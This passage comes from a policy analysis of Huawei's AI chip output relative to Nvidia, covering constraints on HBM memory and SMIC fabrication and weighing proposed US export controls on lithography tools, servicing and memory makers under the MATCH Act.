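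That chip, the Ascend 950PR, went into mass production early in 2026. It probably uses a slower, more plentiful type of memory that CXMT already makes in volume, and it moves data half as fast as the 910C. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the prompt. This stage needs a lot of computation but less data traffic. Splitting the work between two kinds of chip partly overcomes the limits of slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

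Epoch AI's total includes 750,000 of these chips. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 are 950DTs (the version of the 950 with faster memory) with smuggled HBM. Only 240,000, also 950DTs, use Chinese HBM. That is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 250,000, although a 950DT needs only four HBM stacks, half as many as a 910C.

Even an estimate of 240,000 chips may be too high. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without saying where it came from. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would drop from 3.8 percent of Nvidia's to about 3.3 percent.

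Prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. At the new price, it offers about half as much. Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, even as it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

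Huawei has still done better than IFP expected. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is about 230,000 B300-equivalents, well above the top of IFP's range. But Epoch AI also expects more from Nvidia than IFP did. With Epoch AI's figures for both companies, IFP's method gives a US lead of about 21 times, the bottom of the December range.

### Millions of dies, a few percent of Nvidia's output

Even if SMIC makes millions of dies, Huawei can produce only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. In the example above, 3.2 million of the 4 million dies made each month don't fully work. Each chip needs two of the remaining dies, and the supply of memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia, whose average chip is six to seven times as powerful. By that estimate, Nvidia produces about 26 times as much computing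 power as Huawei.

More memory alone would not close the gap with Nvidia. Based on IFP's figures, a 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's processing power. The full 3.6 million 910Cs a year would equal about 2.7 million H100s, or 12 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. That would still matter a great deal to Chinese AI companies.

### Why the low estimates could be wrong

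Official estimates have already been wrong, which is the strongest reason for caution. In June 2025, the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now attributes four times that number to Huawei alone. Much of the difference came from TSMC dies and Korean memory, which Huawei cannot easily get again. Still, the official figure badly understated the number of chips reaching Chinese data centres.

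Total processing power also doesn't reflect Huawei's main strength, connecting many weak chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 of its own chips, and Huawei planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. Heim estimated that about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs could do the work of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, though they would need more electricity and engineering. China could therefore concentrate its chips to train a few leading models. But clustering doesn't give China more chips, and Ascends in a training cluster can't serve users elsewhere. Huawei's software also wastes more of each chip's processing power than Nvidia's does. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

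Other Chinese companies add to the total. Cambricon aims to ship about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to TrendForce, and its current flagship probably uses SMIC's N+2 process. However, Cambricon competes with Huawei for memory and wafers, so its output partly displaces Huawei's. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend made at SMIC takes about eight months from the first wafer step to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, Tom's Hardware reports. Chips that use memory arriving this autumn may therefore not be sold until well into 2027, unless SMIC has already stockpiled dies.

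The biggest unknown is how fast China can expand HBM production. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 per month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. From this, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead in usable memory over Huawei's Chinese suppliers will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. The lead in computing power would shrink much less, from about 200 times to 100, because Nvidia's chips will be improving faster than Huawei's. Both ratios leave out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and the 950PR. SMIC's process would then matter more, since Huawei would have the memory but still lack dies as good as Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going to HBM as at the end of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That is at least 13 times its output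 in 2026, but only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

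## What do the analysts want done about DUV tools, servicing and memory?

Analysts at CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) want Washington to stop China from buying older immersion machines and to end servicing for the ones it already owns. CNAS's analysts also back limits on China's memory makers. Most of these measures are in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced on April 2, 2026. Congressional leaders now plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Institute for Progress's two 2025 reports on Huawei's output instead address whether to sell Nvidia's chips to China.

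Allen has wanted tighter controls since at least 2023, but his findings about SMIC raise doubts about how much some of these measures would achieve.

### Older DUV machines

Only the most advanced immersion machines are off limits to all of China. The allies withhold less advanced ones only from particular companies and factories, so most Chinese firms can still buy them. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), by Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan, calls this a loophole and reports that Chinese buyers took 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024. A restricted company can also obtain a machine after it has been sold to another firm, much as SMIC took over American tools from SiEn and Pensun.

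Nie, Dorsey and Egan propose banning the sale of any immersion machine to anyone in China. They would negotiate the ban with the Netherlands and Japan, and use the foreign direct product rule if the talks failed. Under the ban, officials would no longer have to work out who will really use a machine.

In *The Lithography Loophole*, an AEI report, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) propose basing the rule on what a machine can do instead. Regulators would set thresholds for properties such as wavelength, lens aperture size and overlay accuracy (how precisely one exposure lines up with the last). Any machine above the thresholds would face a presumption of denial for every buyer in China. The government would not have to prove that a seller knew about misuse, and some DUV machines could stay on sale.

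The thresholds would be hard to set. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC has been testing a machine designed for 28 nm chips to make 7 nm ones. A threshold strict enough to cover that machine would also keep it from fabs that do make 28 nm chips, so in practice the AEI rule might differ little from CNAS's ban. They also expect China to try buying a machine in pieces through other countries, but argue that assembling one from parts is much harder than buying it whole, and that controls on vital components could follow.

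A bigger problem is that SMIC may not need more lithography machines. By Allen's 2025 account, it already owned enough for 85,000 wafers per month, well above SemiAnalysis's forecast of 60,000 for 2026. The AEI report's own figures point the same way. It estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, each capable of 2.4 million passes a year at full speed. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and SMIC has to repeat a dozen or so of them two to four times, so 100 passes per wafer is a fair round number:

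90 machines × 2,400,000 passes / 100 passes per wafer = 2.16 million wafers a year

Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. At a 20 percent yield, each Ascend 910B wafer produces 16 good dies. Meeting the target at that rate would take 100,000 wafers, less than 5 percent of what the machines bought in one year could expose. No fab runs its machines at full speed all year, and many of the 90 bought must have gone to makers of memory and older chips, but a tenth of the theoretical capacity would be enough. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves think China's existing fleet will "almost certainly" meet the target.

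A sales ban would therefore have little effect on SMIC's output now. It would matter more as China expands production, because Hua Hong needs its own machines to use the processes SMIC is licensing to it, and finer processes need more passes per wafer. The case for countrywide rules is stronger for the etching, deposition and inspection tools that SMIC lacked in 2024. These tools are largely American, so Washington could close much of that gap in the controls without waiting for the Dutch.

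### Servicing

The 2022 rules stopped American companies from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML still services its machines in China despite US pressure on the Dutch government. Nie, Dorsey and Egan write that only ASML can do this specialised work. They cite an industry expert who says the machines need servicing about every six months, and they estimate that regular maintenance may keep a machine running for up to 30 years.

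They predict that without servicing, China's immersion fleet would degrade significantly "in just a year". FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the MATCH Act, expects that ending service could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. Both forecasts come from advocates of a servicing ban, and no country has tried one on this scale.

SMIC kept running after it lost American support in 2022, reportedly with some help from South Korean firms, so the nearest precedent is discouraging. But SMIC never lost ASML's support, which would be harder to replace than that of most American suppliers. ASML ships 90 percent of the world's immersion machines, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. The German company Zeiss dominates the precision optics that lithography needs, and a lens is harder for a Korean or Chinese firm to copy than a pump or a valve.

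Chinese engineers could still learn to do more of the servicing. CNAS's analysts reply that China has few top lithography engineers, and that those who keep old ASML machines running can't also design new Chinese ones. SMIC might more easily soften a servicing ban for a while by stripping spare machines for parts. If it uses only 60,000 of its 85,000 wafers per month of lithography capacity, more than a quarter of its machines are spare, a surplus that also weakens a sales ban.

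Allen concluded in 2023 that restrictions had a clear path to shutting down SMIC's factories only if the allies imposed them on all of China simultaneously and without warning. The MATCH Act would give months of notice after becoming law, on top of the eight months Congress has already been debating it. Chinese fabs can use that time to stockpile spare parts, as Chinese buyers did with HBM before the 2024 ban. They can't stockpile visits from ASML's engineers or future software updates, so advance notice would weaken that part of a ban less.

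The analysts also disagree about which machines a ban should cover. Fedasiuk and Torres would end service for any machine above their performance thresholds, whoever owns it. The MATCH Act bases its servicing rule mainly on the factory. A factory-based rule spares Chinese fabs that make only older chips, but officials have to know what each fab makes, which can be hard, as with SMIC's two fabs joined by a bridge.

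### Memory

Since December 2024, the United States has restricted sales of HBM to China, but Chinese companies can still buy many of the tools for making it. The MATCH Act as introduced would have stopped sales of the etching and deposition tools for through-silicon vias, the metal-filled vertical holes that connect the dies in a memory stack. The bill also covered every fab of the memory maker CXMT. In CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), Egan and Nie support the bill and note that it would restrict CXMT for the first time. CNAS's December piece also proposed bringing South Korea into the allied agreement because of the country's strong position in HBM.

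Of the three measures, a ban on selling chipmaking tools to CXMT would probably reduce Huawei's output soonest. Huawei is now limited by its supply of memory rather than by SMIC's output of dies. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to expand HBM production twentyfold by 2028, which would require a great many tools. SMIC already has spare lithography machines, but CXMT presumably has yet to install most of the tools it needs, so a ban on new sales could still stop much of the growth. If CXMT has quietly stockpiled tools, the effect would come later.

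The main weakness is that China's toolmakers are generally better at etching and deposition than at lithography, so CXMT could buy those tools from them instead. The bill partly addresses this by treating Chinese toolmakers like advanced fabs, which would deny them American and allied components. The effect would depend on how many foreign parts their machines still contain.

### Would tighter controls help China's toolmakers?

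The strongest objection to all three measures is that they would push China to build its own tools sooner and deprive allied companies of the revenue that pays for their research. At CSIS, *The End of Export Controls* makes the first point, and Wessner doubts that controls can do more than delay China. ASML, too, says the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese toolmaking and calls it a terrible idea, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

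Nie, Dorsey and Egan answer that "that ship has sailed", because China has pursued its own chip industry for more than a decade and new restrictions won't change that goal. They are right about the goal, but this is little evidence of how restrictions would affect China's pace. In their April piece, Egan and Nie acknowledge that US controls have intensified China's efforts. They argue more convincingly there that sales and servicing also help China, because its engineers learn from imported machines and the people who maintain them.

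Allen replied in 2024 that China had advanced most where there were no controls, the opposite of what one would expect if controls were the main reason for Chinese toolmaking progress. But this comparison can't show that controls slowed China down, because governments chose to restrict tools that China could not make. The MATCH Act writes this criterion into its definition, which covers equipment that no "country of concern" produces in high volume with comparable capabilities. Under such a rule, China will look weakest wherever controls apply, even if the controls have no effect. EUV machines, for example, would be extremely hard to copy whether or not ASML could sell them to China.

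A fairer test would follow one type of tool before and after its restriction, alongside a similar tool that stayed on sale. Nobody seems to have done this carefully, and the scattered evidence is mixed. Chinese companies are trying hard in the restricted fields. SMIC has been testing an immersion machine from the Chinese startup Yuliangsheng, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine. According to CNAS, however, the EUV prototype will not be commercially viable before 2030. China also kept buying foreign tools, spending $38 billion with the five largest allied suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022.

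The effect of a ban probably differs by tool. A fab that can't buy from ASML has a reason to put up with a worse Chinese machine, and its complaints help the Chinese maker improve. Where China is many years behind, as in lithography, a ban can still work for several years before those improvements matter. But where a Chinese product is nearly good enough, a ban may mostly give its maker new customers. This is a reason to restrict only a short list of tools that China can't replace, and to drop tools from the list as China becomes able to replace them.

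### What it would cost the allies

China accounted for nearly $12 billion of ASML's sales in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, but that share should fall to about 20 percent in 2026. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. CNAS's analysts think the allies can bear this because demand for AI chips is growing so quickly that new fabs elsewhere will need machines. ASML's falling dependence on China lends their view some support.

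The allies have a stronger complaint about fairness. Egan and Nie admit that Washington is asking European and Japanese companies to give up Chinese revenue while American companies may still sell some advanced AI chips in China. They say the United States should tighten its own chip sales too. They also say coordination is hard because no country wants to leave the Chinese market first.

Like Fedasiuk and Torres, they want Washington to negotiate first and use the foreign direct product rule only as a last resort. Washington has leverage because ASML's light sources come from Cymer in California. Egan and Nie judged that relations had already absorbed so many shocks that one more "is unlikely to be the breaking point".

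The Dutch have reacted more angrily than that suggests. Faisal (2026) reports in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December. The Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers to oppose it, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). These protests don't show whether the Netherlands would defy the law once it passed. But servicing depends on Dutch engineers, so Washington would find a ban much harder to enforce if the Dutch government were hostile than if it helped.

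### How the MATCH Act changed

On April 21, CNAS and AEI's analysts discussed an outdated version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Baumgartner had softened it the day before in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June he offered a third version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the defence bill.

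| | April 2 | April 20 | June 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales of covered tools to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| DUV machines | Names every immersion machine | Refers to entries in the US control list | Refers to entries in the US control list |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence |
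| Tools for through-silicon vias | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Not named | Not named |

All three versions exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, and expire after five years. If the allies do not adopt matching controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department must apply US controls to the allies' exports. A presumption of denial is weaker than a policy of denial because an applicant can argue for an exception.

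The servicing change is smaller than it looks. The later versions do not say how strictly officials should judge licence applications to send engineers, so a future administration could approve most of them. But the presumption of denial still applies to goods going to a covered fab, including spare parts. The later versions also point officials to General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars people from dealing in or servicing goods under US jurisdiction if they know the goods were part of an export violation. This fits the legal argument of Nie, Dorsey and Egan, who say that advanced Chinese fabs probably obtained some of their tools illegally.

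The June version of the bill cut more from the memory provisions. It covers tools for through-silicon vias only if they match a listed control number or if officials add them in a later review. CXMT's fabs count only if they make chips that US rules class as advanced, or if the company was already under certain US restrictions on January 1, 2026. Hua Hong's advanced fabs would still count, but its older ones would no longer count automatically. The June version also lets officials report to Congress in confidence and requires them to consult the allies about which tools to cover.

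On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed to include them. The final text was not yet public on December 4. According to Faisal, it requires a licence for servicing, as the April and June drafts did, but gives allies 150 days instead of 240. If the bill became law at the end of December, 150 days would run to late May 2027 and 240 days to late August, before any extension.

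ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that once the controls were law, no future president could undo them alone. That would address one of the allies' complaints, that US policy keeps changing. It would also make the controls harder to trade away in talks with Beijing.
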